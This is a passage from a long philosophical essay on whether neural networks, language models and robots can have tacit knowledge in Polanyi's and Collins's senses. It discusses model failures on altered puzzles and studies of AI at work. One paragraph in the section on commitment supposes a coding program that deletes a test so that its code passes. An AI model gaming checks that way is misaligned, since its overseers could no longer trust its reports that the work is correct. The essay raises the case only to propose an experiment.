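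The first of these similarities is real but proves little. The staircase lamp also combines its inputs, and the effect of raising one switch depends on the position of the other, yet nobody would say that the lamp attends from its switches to its light. The comparison with the student's clues confuses two kinds of difficulty. The student can't rely on a clue and attend to it at the same time, whereas an engineer can record every activation in a network without changing its answer. The engineer is more like Polanyi's imagined physiologist, who traces everything that happens in a man's eyes and brain but does not see what the man sees. Whether a network can have tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense depends on whether it has anything that corresponds to the man's point of view.

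In a later paper, *Polanyi's Relevance for the Future of Philosophy* (2026), Lowney calls recent progress in AI "a strong validation" of Polanyi's insights. That progress supports one of them, that people acquire skills such as recognising faces without first having rules for them. But Polanyi also thought that recognising a face takes an act of conscious integration. If networks recognise faces without any awareness, then either awareness isn't necessary for the task, which would refute part of Polanyi's theory, or networks do it differently from people, which would protect the theory but make the success of networks much weaker evidence for it.

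Lowney accepts that today's networks mimic tacit knowing without dwelling in their clues, and that they are unlikely to have subjective experience. He can therefore claim only that networks support Polanyi's account of how clues combine.

### Does anything in a network attend?

In his master's thesis, Thalmann grants that a network integrates many small elements that nobody can list as reasons. But he denies that the network means anything by its output, and compares it to a hammer, which has no idea of the nail. In his view, when a network labels a photograph "cat", the label helps reduce a measured error, and people supply its meaning.

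A simple image classifier supports his view. It outputs only a position in a list, such as number 7, which a separate file translates as "cat". If someone swapped "cat" and "dog" in that file, the network would work exactly as before. A language model is a harder case because the word "cat" affects what it produces about mice, vets and allergies, so swapping the two words only in its output would turn much of its text into nonsense. Even so, a system that attends to nothing might have rich connections between words.

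The component of these models that engineers call "attention" can give weight to a hundred words at once, and giving weight to a word doesn't stop the network from using it. Polanyi's focal awareness is different, because focusing on something we rely on can stop us from using it, as the pianist shows.

The pianist example also suggests an experiment that would tell us more about how closely a model resembles the pianist than general remarks about layers do. A researcher could ask a language model to describe each step of a task while doing it, and see whether its performance suffers. If it did, the model would share one feature of Polanyi's from-to relation, though the cause might be more ordinary, such as an inaccurate description leading to errors in later steps. If performance didn't suffer, the model would differ from the pianist in a way that has nothing to do with consciousness.

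No such experiment could show that the model is conscious of what it is doing. Whether that matters depends on which of Polanyi's examples we start from. If tacit knowing requires conscious attention, as his account of people implies, there is little reason to credit current networks with it. If only human tacit knowing requires conscious attention, the amoeba can still count as knowing tacitly, and a network can't be excluded for lacking such attention.

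### A body to dwell in

A blind man learns about the pavement by touching it with his stick, but most networks learn about pavements from texts, photographs and labels. Thalmann calls such data a residue of human indwelling, because people have already decided what to notice, name and record. He accepts that people never meet the world unfiltered either, since their senses and concepts shape whatever they experience. But he argues that a person lives with her filters and suffers the consequences if her ways of coping break down.

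The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI for decades, also considered the body central to skill. By Lowney's account, he claimed that computers would never drive cars, because they need explicit instructions and nobody can spell out the skills of driving that way. Cars now drive themselves through traffic, so his prediction was wrong. His point about instructions has held up better, since engineers rely on trained networks for much of what they couldn't write down.

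Charles Taylor and Dreyfus later argued, following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that our ability to represent things rests on our bodily ability to deal with them. If they are right, a model trained only on text lacks the foundation of knowledge, however well it writes about driving. Tests could show whether such models make characteristic mistakes about weight, balance or reach. But the absence of such mistakes would not show whether knowledge needs a bodily foundation or people merely happen to acquire it through their bodies.

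The animals Polanyi discusses all have bodies and none has a language, which supports the requirement of a body and means it can't be dismissed as a peculiarity of human knowing. But Polanyi also wrote that "little of our mind lives in our natural body", and that a truly human intellect depends on speech and print. A language model is trained on plenty of print. For Polanyi, though, language extends a body that the speaker already has, as a stick extends an arm, and a language model would have language without a body for it to extend.

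### What the knower stakes

Training reduces a network's errors, but that is not the same as the birdwatcher's commitment to the claim that there is a hawk. In a 1950 paper quoted by Blum, Polanyi denied that a machine could produce universally valid results, because a result is valid in this sense only if somebody is committed to it. When a calculator shows that 12 × 12 is 144, only the person who accepts the answer is making a claim about numbers. Thalmann similarly argues that a network's standard of success comes from outside the network, because its makers chose the measure of error.

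That can't be the whole difference, because animals did not choose their standards either. Evolution shaped the lion to catch antelopes. But the lion has a stake in the result, since it goes hungry if it misjudges the leap. When a network mislabels a photograph, training changes its weights, but the network isn't worse off in any obvious sense.

The birdwatcher's kind of commitment includes answering for her claim, which a lion can't do, so it seems to be a condition for human knowledge rather than for knowledge in general. Having something at stake is a better candidate for a general condition, because this is true even of an amoeba.

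Part of this dispute can be tested by experiment. Suppose a program writes some code, runs a test, and rewrites the code until the test passes. If it leaves the test alone and keeps looking for faults the test would miss, its behaviour is directed at getting the code right. If it deletes the test whenever it can, its behaviour is directed only at passing. Researchers can find out which description fits, and the answer may differ between systems. These experiments can't show whether a system is committed to anything if it reliably seeks the right answer but has nothing to lose.

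### Knowledge that a person can show

In *Tacit Knowledge* (2013), the philosophers Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton treat tacit knowledge as a person's practical knowledge, an account that doesn't depend on Polanyi's psychology of attention. As Thalmann explains, they reject both the idea that all knowledge can be put into general instructions that hold in any context and the idea that some knowledge can't be expressed at all. A violin teacher can't write instructions that would let any reader hold the bow correctly, but she can hold it correctly herself, say "like this", and move her pupil's thumb. In Gascoigne and Thornton's terms, she can *articulate* her knowledge in context but can't *codify* it.

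On their view, what a network has learned would not be tacit knowledge if nobody, including the network, could show it in any way.

Some networks can do a little of what the teacher does. A chatbot helping someone write a tactful letter can give an example, point out a clumsy phrase in her draft and correct her next attempt. AlphaZero did less, since it supplied the moves but the researchers chose which positions would be instructive. A teaching experiment could test how well a system picks the example a particular learner needs. But Gascoigne and Thornton are describing a person's knowledge, and teaching as well as the violinist would not make a chatbot a person.

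### Robots that act and learn

A robot is a better candidate than a network that only labels pictures, because it has a body of a sort and what happens when it acts can correct it. Héder concludes that autonomous robots already are tacit knowers, "at least on the level of animals". His reasons are that they have a point where information and control come together, which he equates with Polanyi's active centre; that they work by principles that physics alone doesn't explain; and that they have little or no ability to put what they know into words. He argues that denying they are tacit knowers would mean exempting them from the structure of tacit knowing even though they do almost everything we do. He counts Dreyfus among those who pick out something computers lack and then insist that real intelligence requires it.

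The reasons are weaker than the conclusion. Polanyi's wristwatch also works by principles that physics doesn't explain, and it can't put anything into words. The remaining reason is the active centre, but if this is only a place where information and control meet, a thermostat has one. Héder needs a richer idea of the centre, perhaps one that includes learning to use new tools and pursuing a goal as circumstances change. Some robots might meet that standard, and engineers could test whether they do.

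A robot arm given a stick for the first time might, after some practice, use the forces its sensors register at the wrist to work out where the tip is touching something. It might then reach for objects as if the arm had become longer. This would match much of what Polanyi said about the stick, except that he was describing where a person *feels* the contact. Héder could call this indwelling, while Lowney would ask whether the robot experiences anything, even if they agreed on all the measurements.

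The table separates what experiments could show from what a follower of Polanyi has to decide without them.

| Requirement | What experiments could show | What the theory has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Attending from clues to a whole | Whether describing its own steps makes a system worse at a task | Whether attending has to be conscious |
| Dwelling in a body | Whether a robot comes to use a tool as part of its arm | Whether only a living body counts |
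| Commitment | Whether a system seeks right answers or only high scores | Whether the system must have something to lose |

A robot could be built with needs, such as finding its own electricity and avoiding damage. The lion didn't choose to need food, so it wouldn't help Thalmann to reply that designers imposed the robot's needs. A stronger reply would be that hunger matters to the lion but a flat battery doesn't matter to the robot. That returns to the question of whether machines can have experiences. Lowney thinks consciousness might arise from materials other than living tissue, given the right body, social life and degree of independence.

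Polanyi's followers could deny that amoebae know anything. They could then require conscious attention for tacit knowledge, which would exclude today's robots, without having to explain why a single cell qualifies. But Polanyi regarded human skill as continuous with what animals can do, so his followers would have to say where in the animal kingdom tacit knowing begins.

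## Can a system trained on records learn what communities never write down?

Polanyi asked what goes on in a person who knows something tacitly. Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the laser builders, treats knowledge as "stuff" that people pass around, and asks how it gets from one person to another. His approach bears on language models because they learn from what people have written. If some knowledge passes only between people who spend time together, a system trained on records ought to lack it.

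### Strings

Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) begins with explicit knowledge because he thought nobody had properly worked out what it is. He calls knowledge explicit if people can pass it on through *strings*. A string is any physical thing with a pattern, such as ink on a page, sound waves in the air or marks the sea leaves on a beach. It has no meaning until somebody interprets it. In an example Thalmann quotes, the Mona Lisa's smile is a combination of the paint and the person looking at it. Tacit knowledge is what strings don't or can't convey, so a learner has to get it through direct contact with people who have it.

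Collins lists four ways of making something explicit:

- *Elaboration:* a longer string works where a short one failed, as when a recipe explains what "fold in" means.
- *Transformation:* somebody changes the string into a more useful physical form, for example by printing out a digital file.
- *Mechanisation:* somebody builds a machine that does what a person did, such as a bread maker.
- *Explanation:* somebody describes the causes scientifically, as Polanyi's formula does for balancing on a bicycle.

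The weight file of a face-recognition network is a string too, though nobody can read it. A computer that runs the file makes the skill of recognising faces explicit by Collins's definition, because it mechanises the skill.

In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Tim Thornton objects to this with the example of a skilled typist who hits the right keys without looking. If mechanisation makes knowledge explicit, her knowledge became less tacit when somebody built an automatic typing machine, even if she never heard of it. Thornton calls this "action at a distance" and concludes that Collins is analysing tasks, not what anyone knows about them. The objection is a good one, because the same reasoning implies that a grandmother's ability to recognise her grandson became less tacit when engineers trained a face-recognition network. But an account of which tasks strings can convey still helps us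 work out what a system could learn from records.

### Relational, somatic and collective

Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge by the reason that each stays untold. Most real skills involve all three.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit only because of how people happen to deal with one another. A master may keep a trick from his apprentice, a teacher may not realise what her pupil needs to hear, or nobody may have noticed what matters. The new laser had a capacitor about the size of a car battery, and scientists working from circuit diagrams put it on the bench. That required a long lead, whose high inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) stopped the laser from working. People who had spent time with a working laser copied its design, in which the capacitor hung upside down just above the electrode. This kept the lead short, so they didn't need to understand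 inductance to avoid the problem. Scientists later worked out the reason and wrote it down.

Thornton doubts that the copiers had any *knowledge* about the lead, since its length was a by-product of copying. A clearer case appears in *Troubling the Tacit* (2022), a review of Collins's book by a researcher who filmed firefighters searching a building. They kept stopping for 5 to 30 seconds, but afterwards remembered moving continuously. When the researcher added sound to the film, it showed that they stopped whenever their commander spoke on the radio. The firefighters then explained that they couldn't hear him while working.

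A network can pick up such habits if they leave a trace in its data. Given enough photographs of lasers that worked and lasers that didn't, it might learn to detect the hanging capacitor, even if no caption mentioned it. It can also pick up regularities that its makers wouldn't want it to use. Thalmann cites a 2018 study in which networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied partly on marks that revealed which hospital had taken the image. The doctors and developers had overlooked these marks, but could describe them once someone found them.

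*Somatic* tacit knowledge is tacit because of what human bodies and brains are like. A cyclist can't use the formula for balancing because she would fall over before she finished the calculation. On an asteroid with hardly any gravity, Collins says, she would topple so slowly that she could look up each correction in a booklet. In other cases people don't need instructions. A warehouseman who couldn't draw a map of his shelves can still walk straight to the part a customer describes.

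Weights are useless to a human reader for a similar reason. A model with 70 billion weights does roughly one multiplication per weight for each word it produces. Someone doing one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need more than 2,200 years to work out the first word. With enough time she could follow the instructions, so the obstacle is human speed rather than anything missing from the file.

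*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Cyclists in traffic need to know when and how to catch a driver's eye without provoking him, and that knowledge differs between Amsterdam and Delhi, whereas changing gear is much the same everywhere. Collins suggests thinking of all the brains connected by speech as one big neural network. Each person draws on what the group knows, and her knowledge slowly goes out of date if she loses touch with the group.

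Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, which puts it within reach of a machine, but that collective knowledge can't be, "as far as we can foresee". He argues that nobody can explain how people become members of a society and keep up with its changes, so nobody can build a machine that does it. He allows that some genius may one day find out how. He also thinks people can pick up much of this knowledge through talk alone. The physicist Stephen Hawking, for example, could keep up with his community although he could hardly move. So a language model's lack of a body, which matters so much to Polanyi's followers, is not Collins's main objection.

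He still holds that machines and animals know nothing, because they do not share our social and intentional life. But he admits that something is "not quite squared-away" in treating knowledge as stuff that anyone can pass around while insisting that only people can know things.

### Growing up on the internet

Collins first made this argument against programs that followed written rules. Such a program would need an attendant to tell it about every new idiom, and Collins said that all the social intelligence would be the attendant's. Neural networks weaken the argument because they can learn a new idiom from examples. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that neural networks come much closer to human socialisation, but argues that reading the internet is not the same as being socialised.

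A child starts out in a small group that always calls a rattle a rattle. Collins speculates that this stability gives her the idea of truth, and with it the beginnings of a moral sense. A language model starts instead with text, in which cranks and experts may write equally well. Collins imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and has only the internet to learn from. He thinks she would never form a stable picture of the world, even though she is conscious. Developers try to make up for the missing stage by having people rate a model's answers, which socialises it after it has learned from text.

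The baby is only a thought experiment, and models may be better than she is at telling whose opinion is whose. When Collins and a colleague asked a panel of models in April 2025 whether vaccines cause autism, all of them answered no, although many people claim online that they do. The two researchers attributed this to the weight of published science, corrections by developers, or both. Either way, the models agreed with experts on a question that experts have settled in writing. Agreeing with experts is a harder test when little has yet been written about the question.

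### The paper that physicists ignored

The colleague was the computer scientist Simon Thorne. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that scientists at the front of a field rely on collective tacit knowledge that models can't get. Their main example is about gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that physicists detect by sending laser light down long tubes containing a vacuum. A physics professor had written a radical critique of this method. Collins sent the critique to a small group of specialists and asked if they would follow it up.

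They would not, although one of them remarked that the author clearly knew how to write a scientific paper. Collins put together eight reasons. The first was his own, that training directs scientists' attention to some journals and assumptions and away from others. The physicists supplied the rest:

- Something about the style was wrong.
- They had never heard of the journal.
- They had never heard of the author.
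- They had not come across this article, or a similar one by him.
- He had achieved little in science.
- The journal and the paper kept to a small circle of authors who cited one another.
- It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, and such attacks were past their sell-by date.

Collins and Thorne think nearly all of these judgements are tacit. Physicists acquire them mostly by talking to one another in small groups, and language models don't take part in those conversations. A model might reach the same verdict because few other papers make the same claim, but on that basis it would reject every new idea. Physicists sometimes consider a strange idea, especially from someone they respect, as they did when Joe Weber claimed that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed.

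The list makes the case look weaker, because the physicists could state seven of the reasons when Collins asked, and anyone with a search engine can check an author's record or see who cites a journal. The physicists probably couldn't state how much each reason should count, or when to make an exception. Collins and Thorne also don't report showing the paper to a language model, so their example shows how physicists reach such a judgement but not whether a model would reach a different one.

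They expect models to learn from speech soon, but doubt that recordings would be enough. Collins spent 45 years among these physicists and can discuss their work with them, but he says he still lacks something behind their judgements because he never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole.

### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne tested models on the Monty Hall puzzle. A game-show host shows a contestant three boxes, one with a car inside and two with goats. She picks box A. He opens box C, which he knows contains a goat, and offers to let her switch to box B. She should switch, because her first choice had a 1 in 3 chance of being right, which leaves a 2 in 3 chance that the car is in B.

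In 2023 the blogger Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could simply look for the car. Later versions gave the right answer. Collins and Thorne suspect that people had discussed Fraser's example online, or that developers had corrected the mistake by hand. They therefore made up a new version, in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game. A survivor may well prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. That reverses the advice:

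| The contestant wants | Chance if she keeps A | Chance if she switches to B |
|---|---|---|
| The car | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| A goat | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

In the last week of April 2025 they gave this version to 20 models, including several each from OpenAI and Google. All 20 recommended switching. Seven mentioned the apocalypse or the survivors, but none considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. Claude, for instance, answered that the mathematics remained the same even with limited resources.

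They also asked people and received 14 replies. They left out two that gave no explanation and two that disputed the solution to the original puzzle. The other ten respondents all raised the possibility that the contestant might prefer a goat. Not all of them got the odds right, and one wanted to switch to the open box, where she could see a goat.

The panels are small, but even if we count the four rejected replies as missing the point, 10 of 14 people saw it and none of the 20 models did. Chance would produce a split this extreme about once in 131,000 tries if all the replies were independent, but they were not, because models from one company share much of their training. The two groups also faced different tasks. Collins and Thorne first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, which might lead anyone to wonder why the new question mentioned an apocalypse. The models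 received only the new question, so a fairer comparison would give them the same introduction.

### More writing or better reasoning?

Collins and Thorne infer from the history of the glass doors that models often seem to get cleverer only because people have written more. Models fail at a new puzzle until somebody discusses it in public or a developer inserts the answer. They accept that better designs and training also improve models, but they claim that sudden success with one kind of puzzle is not a sign of better reasoning, and they conclude that "the intelligence" is in the people.

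One of their observations does not fit this well. Collins tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, which the paper calls a puzzle. Probably few people had written about that version. The model may have learned from discussions of the glass doors that any clue to the car's position matters more than the odds, but applying that idea to droppings requires some generalisation.

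Collins and Thorne mention another explanation for the apocalypse result, which they call *overshadowing*. In overshadowing, people have written so much about a question that a model gives the usual answer even when someone has changed the question. They take two examples from the writer Nikhil Anand. He told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. It answered 50%, as if he had asked about Schrödinger's cat, which starts out alive. He also asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat in a boat that holds them both. The model's answer had the farmer going back and forth, as he must in the old riddle that adds a wolf and a cabbage.

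If overshadowing caused the failures in April 2025, the models had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it. We could test for that knowledge by asking them, without mentioning Monty Hall, whether a survivor would rather have a goat or a car. If they chose the goat, their mistake in the puzzle would not come from a gap in the written record.

A test of the main claim would need puzzles that nobody had published when the models were trained, and models that couldn't search the web. If newer models solved more of these puzzles than older ones, writing about the puzzles couldn't explain the improvement. A better test would compare models trained on the same text that differed in size or in how their developers had trained them to reason. Without such controls, the claim is hard to refute, because anyone can attribute an unexpected success to a developer's manual correction.

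Testing current models on the apocalypse puzzle would no longer show much, because a model that solves it may be drawing on the published solution. Collins and Thorne predicted that models would solve it within a year or two if their paper was published and discussed, and it came out in April 2026. The paper includes no results for models released after April 2025, so it doesn't show whether later models still fail on puzzles of this kind.

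### What the best support agents do

Evidence from the workplace suggests that records can convey more than their writers meant to put in them. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered questions by online chat. The agents' employer gradually introduced a language model that suggested replies, which the agents could use, change or ignore. The model's developers had trained it on earlier conversations and their outcomes, so it could learn what the successful agents did differently.

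With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents resolved about 30% more. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. New agents with the tool did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

We would expect this pattern if the model was passing on the habits of the best agents, who had little to learn from it. Beginners might also gain most from a faster way of typing or looking things up. But weaker agents began to write more like the strongest ones, and agents who had used the tool had evidently learned something from it, because they kept some of their advantage when it broke down.

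Nobody had to write down how to calm an angry customer, because the records already contained thousands of written exchanges in which good agents did it. Their skill was partly relational, in Collins's terms, since they may not have known what made them successful. It was also partly collective, because what counts as a tactful reply depends on the customers and changes over time. A system trained on these records seems to have picked up some of both. The gains were largest for fairly rare problems, which few agents had met but which appeared in the training data often enough for the system to learn from them. This gives some support to Collins and Thorne, because a tool of this kind cannot help with a problem that has never come up.

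### Skill that stays in the hands

A chat records everything the agent did except her thoughts, but most manual work leaves no such record. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together model a complicated virology procedure. Some could use language models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet.

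The main result showed no significant difference between the groups. Of the participants with a language model, 5.2% completed the core of the procedure, compared with 6.6% of those without one. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other, but even that could have been due to chance.

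The percentages for the whole procedure represent only nine people, so the trial could have missed anything but a very large effect. It also tested whether novices could get a skill from a model, not what the model had learned. The laser builders' experience shows how such an attempt can fail. A novice who doesn't know that a capacitor's position matters won't ask about it, and a model with no camera view of her bench won't mention it. An experienced colleague beside her would notice at once. Models with a camera view might do better, as might models newer than those in the trial.

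The two studies suggest that a model passes on unwritten practice best when the practice takes place in text. But the studies also differ in other ways. The support tool was trained on the company's own conversations and offered help without being asked, whereas the novices used general-purpose models and had to think of their own questions.

### Habits and membership

Thalmann argues that a model could copy all of a community's habits without belonging to it, because members answer to one another. They can correct, trust, promote or exclude each other. If the support tool suggests a joke and the customer takes offence, the manager speaks to the agent who sent it. Engineers may retrain the model, but nobody expects it to apologise for the joke or defend it.

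It is less clear that someone must be answerable to a community to know what it knows. A physicist who retires to a remote island no longer answers to anyone, yet she could still recognise a crank's paper on the day she arrived. By Collins's own account, her judgement would decline only gradually as the field moved on. A model trained on last year's records is in much the same position, except that engineers can update it. Thalmann replies that even frequent updates give the model only a series of snapshots of a practice that others are changing. But the retired physicist also has only an ageing snapshot of her field.

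If collective knowledge belongs to communities, as Collins and Thorne believe and *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) agrees, no single physicist has all of it. She draws on it, and a model may draw on it too. But the model lacks her part in making it. When she takes a strange paper seriously, she risks some of her reputation, and her colleagues may change their minds because she took that risk. A model can recommend the same paper without risking anything. Its recommendation may still influence her colleagues, and Collins worries that people will adjust their standards to language models instead of the other way round.

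Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models to writing, print and internet search, which let people use what others have accumulated. The comparison fits the support tool well, although the tool, unlike a library, also suggests what to say next. It passed on the best agents' habits without being a skilled agent itself. If those agents all left, it would keep suggesting what used to work until somebody supplied it with new conversations.

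## How should the concept of tacit knowledge be revised?

Polanyi and Collins wrote about people, and Davies wrote about networks far smaller than a language model, so their accounts fit today's systems awkwardly. Several writers have proposed changing the concept of knowledge, or of tacit knowledge, instead of stretching the existing one to cover these systems.

Revising a concept means changing what it applies to so that it serves some purpose better. In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the example of "fish", a word people once used for whales and many other animals that lived in water. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales, because they could discover far more that was true of all the animals in the narrower group. Carnap wanted a new concept to be exact and fruitful, but also similar enough to the old one to be used in its place.

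P. F. Strawson answered that replacing a concept with a more exact one may not tell people what they wanted to know. He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

A revision of the concept of tacit knowledge could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an engineer defined tacit knowledge as whatever takes more than a week to find in a network's weights. Her definition would be clear and might help her plan her work, but it wouldn't cover what a cyclist knows. A revision stays on the subject if it still covers the cyclist and the native speaker and contrasts what guides them with what they can state. It can give up less central assumptions, such as that only people know things.

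### What a revised concept has to capture

The experiments on networks suggest six requirements:

- *Reader:* the concept should make clear who can't read the knowledge. Budding notes that an expert system may consult a database that an outside observer can't open. The rules in it are still explicit to the system.
- *Knower:* it should say who or what has the knowledge. This could be the network, a chatbot that combines the network with a web search, the doctor who uses it, or her hospital.
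- *Guidance:* it should distinguish a rule that guides a system from one that merely fits what it does. A network that sorts cats from dogs may fit a rule about ears while it relies on pupils.
- *Degree:* it should allow for networks that partly follow a rule, like the clock-face adder halfway through its training.
- *Error:* it should not count every internal rule as knowledge. In another of Budding's examples, a network learns that doctors are typically male, just as it learns that they wear white coats. One mechanism might carry this stereotype into many answers and so meet Davies's conditions, but a false rule isn't knowledge.
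- *Copying:* it should allow for exact copies that nobody understands, such as copies of a weight file. People can copy without understanding too. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* cites a report that professional Go players now train by imitating a program's moves, although even the best players haven't worked out the principles behind them.

Some of these requirements are in tension. Whether a mechanism guides a network's answers depends on the network, but its reliability also depends on where people use it. The network that recognised horses by a watermark was right about photographs from its own collection and would have failed on others, although the same mechanism would have guided its answers on both. A concept that requires both guidance and reliability therefore implies that the network knew something when classifying photographs from its own collection that it didn't know when classifying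 others.

### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) say that language models have *instrumental* knowledge, which they define by a set of abilities. They contrast it with the *worldly* knowledge people ordinarily have, and ask how far a system with instrumental knowledge might acquire the worldly kind.

Suppose a chatbot tells visitors how to get from a town's station to its museum. It may have learned only the usual reply, or it may have something like a map. To find out, we could tell it that the bridge on the usual route has closed. A chatbot with only the usual reply will still send people to the bridge, whereas one with a map can find another route. There are many possibilities in between, such as knowing only the main streets. Yildirim and Paul accordingly treat worldly knowledge as something a model can have to a degree.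 They suggest that the degree depends on a trade-off between building such a map and meeting the demands of the task.

Goddu and colleagues object that this treats models as agents, and they also resist what it implies about causal understanding. They say Yildirim and Paul take appropriate outputs as evidence that a model has inferred a "task structure", which may reflect causes in the real world. Appropriate outputs are weak evidence of this when the questions are familiar, because a list of stock replies would produce them too. An appropriate answer about the closed bridge is better evidence, because the stock reply is wrong in that case.

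Dividing knowledge into instrumental and worldly also doesn't settle which knowledge is tacit. A cyclist's sense of balance is worldly knowledge that she can't state, while a chatbot that gives directions without a map of the town has instrumental knowledge that it can state.

Paul's *Knowledge in Animals and Machines* goes further and engineers a concept of knowledge for language models, within a taxonomy that runs from worms to models. With a taxonomy, we needn't measure every knower against an adult human. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells, can learn to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill, and it would be odd to ask whether it can justify its choice. But a taxonomy can easily suggest a ranking, and worms and models can't be ranked in any obvious order, since models have language but, unlike worms, arguably have nothing to lose.

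*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* uses the philosopher Ernest Sosa's two grades of knowledge. Someone has "animal" knowledge if she gets something right because she is competent. The higher grade also requires her to judge competently that she can trust her competence in this case. The paper argues that results machines pass only among themselves reach the animal grade at most, though it doesn't claim that no machine could ever make the judgement that the higher grade requires. Researchers could test for part of this ability by seeing whether a model declines to answer questions it would get wrong.

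### Explicitness as ease of use

An English dictionary contains the information that "dreamt" ends in *mt* and that hardly any other word does. But someone who wanted a list of such words would have to read the whole book, because the entries are in alphabetical order. With a reverse dictionary, which sorts the same words by their last letters, they could find them in seconds.

David Kirsh argued in 1990 that information is explicit in a system to the extent that the system can quickly access and use it, whatever form it is stored in. Daniel Dennett had already written in 1983 that a stored formula makes information explicit only if the system also has a mechanism for reading the formula.

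Kirsh's proposal handles degrees of explicitness well, and it makes clear that the network's own access matters. Budding's measure, the amount of interpretation an observer has to do, also comes in degrees, but it concerns the engineer studying the network. When a language model broke its lines at the right width, one question was enough to make the width available for an answer. On Kirsh's view, the question made the width more explicit, even though the engineers' tools had not improved.

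The clock-face adder shows that we also have to ask *what* is explicit. A lookup table of the same sums makes every answer explicit, because the system finds it in one step, but it doesn't make the rule of addition explicit, because nothing in the system can use that rule. The trained adder works out each answer from angles, so its answers are less explicit than the table's. It uses the rule for every sum, but for nothing else.

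The cyclist is a problem for this proposal. She uses information about her balance within a fraction of a second, much faster than she could use a fact about bicycles. If explicitness were only a matter of speed, her sense of balance would be among her most explicit knowledge. A defender of Kirsh therefore has to specify which uses the information should be ready for. Hers is ready for steering but not for explaining, planning or teaching. This keeps the proposal relevant to tacit knowledge, but it replaces a single scale of explicitness with a separate one for each use. The defender then has to decide how many uses knowledge must be ready for before it stops being tacit.

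*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* calls the route to a result *walkable* if a person can repeat each step, change a step and see what follows, and apply the route to a new problem. A formal proof can fail this standard even though a computer can check every line. One program's solution to an olympiad geometry problem took more than a hundred steps, many of which its makers called "extremely tedious to a human reader".

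By the same standard, printing a Go program's weights doesn't make its judgement explicit. Anyone can check the network's computation, but according to the paper, nobody can find the judgement that made it drop one line of play, then change that judgement for a reason and apply it to a different kind of problem. The researchers who extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero did part of this, since they applied a concept to new positions. Walkability is therefore also a matter of degree, and it measures something closer to understanding than to speed.

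### The practice as the knower

Thalmann holds that competence lies mainly in the practice around a network. He credits the network itself with only a thin kind of know-how, that of performing well within the domain of its training, and otherwise calls it an "epistemic instrument".

A weather service is an example of such a practice. It knows how cold it is in a town because people site the thermometers sensibly, compare them with one another and throw out readings that can't be right. A reading from a thermometer that nobody has checked in thirty years is weak evidence of the temperature.

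This proposal handles error well because the checks belong to the knower. It also handles copying, since copying a weight file doesn't copy the practice around it. A network in a well-run hospital would let people know things that an identical copy on a teenager's laptop would not. This difference matters to a patient deciding whether to act on a diagnosis, but it doesn't help a researcher explain why the two copies give the same diagnosis.

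Thalmann also describes a way to give the network's own states a larger role. We could treat its probabilities as degrees of belief if local evidence supports them and they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. But this still relies on people, because somebody has to collect the claims and count how many are true.

Knowledge can also shift from one part of a practice to another. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* cites a study of experienced doctors who used artificial intelligence to help them find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After a few months of routine use, the doctors found fewer adenomas in examinations without it. Because the study was observational, it can't establish that the system caused the decline. If it did, the practice may have known as much as before while the system was running, although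 its doctors knew less. Someone who treats the practice as a single knower could miss this change, but a hospital manager would want to know how much knowledge would remain if the system broke down.

AlphaZero is a harder case for Thalmann. Before researchers extracted its concepts, players, engineers and institutions could use them only by running the program. If the practice knew these concepts, it was only because it included the program, so crediting the program is more informative. Thalmann can give the program some credit, because he calls the practice only the *primary* bearer of competence. But then the know-how he leaves to the network is more substantial than it sounds.

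### Knowledge that stating would destroy

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* bases its own definition of tacitness on a difference between two kinds of unstated knowledge. Some may be stated as soon as somebody finds the right question, while some may be lost when anyone tries to state it. Two of the paper's four authors work for Shuhari System, which sells a version of the computer memory the argument relies on.

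The definition considers a memory, the way it is running (its *regime*) and the queries that someone can put to it. Information is *structurally tacit* if it affects the answer to some query although no available query returns it as an answer. There are two classes:

- It is *contingently tacit* if some new query would return it while the memory keeps running as before.
- It is *regime-bound* if every query that returns it needs a regime in which it no longer exists.

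AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, illustrates the first class. If we can ask it only for its next move, the continuations it considered are tacit. But its search stores them in a tree, so we could read them there without affecting its play. Polanyi's pianist is a human example of the second class, because he loses his fluency when he attends to his fingers.

The memory itself provides the main example of regime-bound information. It divides each item among many blocks and retrieves it by a majority vote. Sometimes two items collide at the same address in a block. The memory can either repair every collision or let the affected blocks abstain. The share of blocks that agree is its confidence in that step, and when it follows a chain of records, it multiplies the steps together:

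confidence in a path = confidence in step 1 × confidence in step 2 × …

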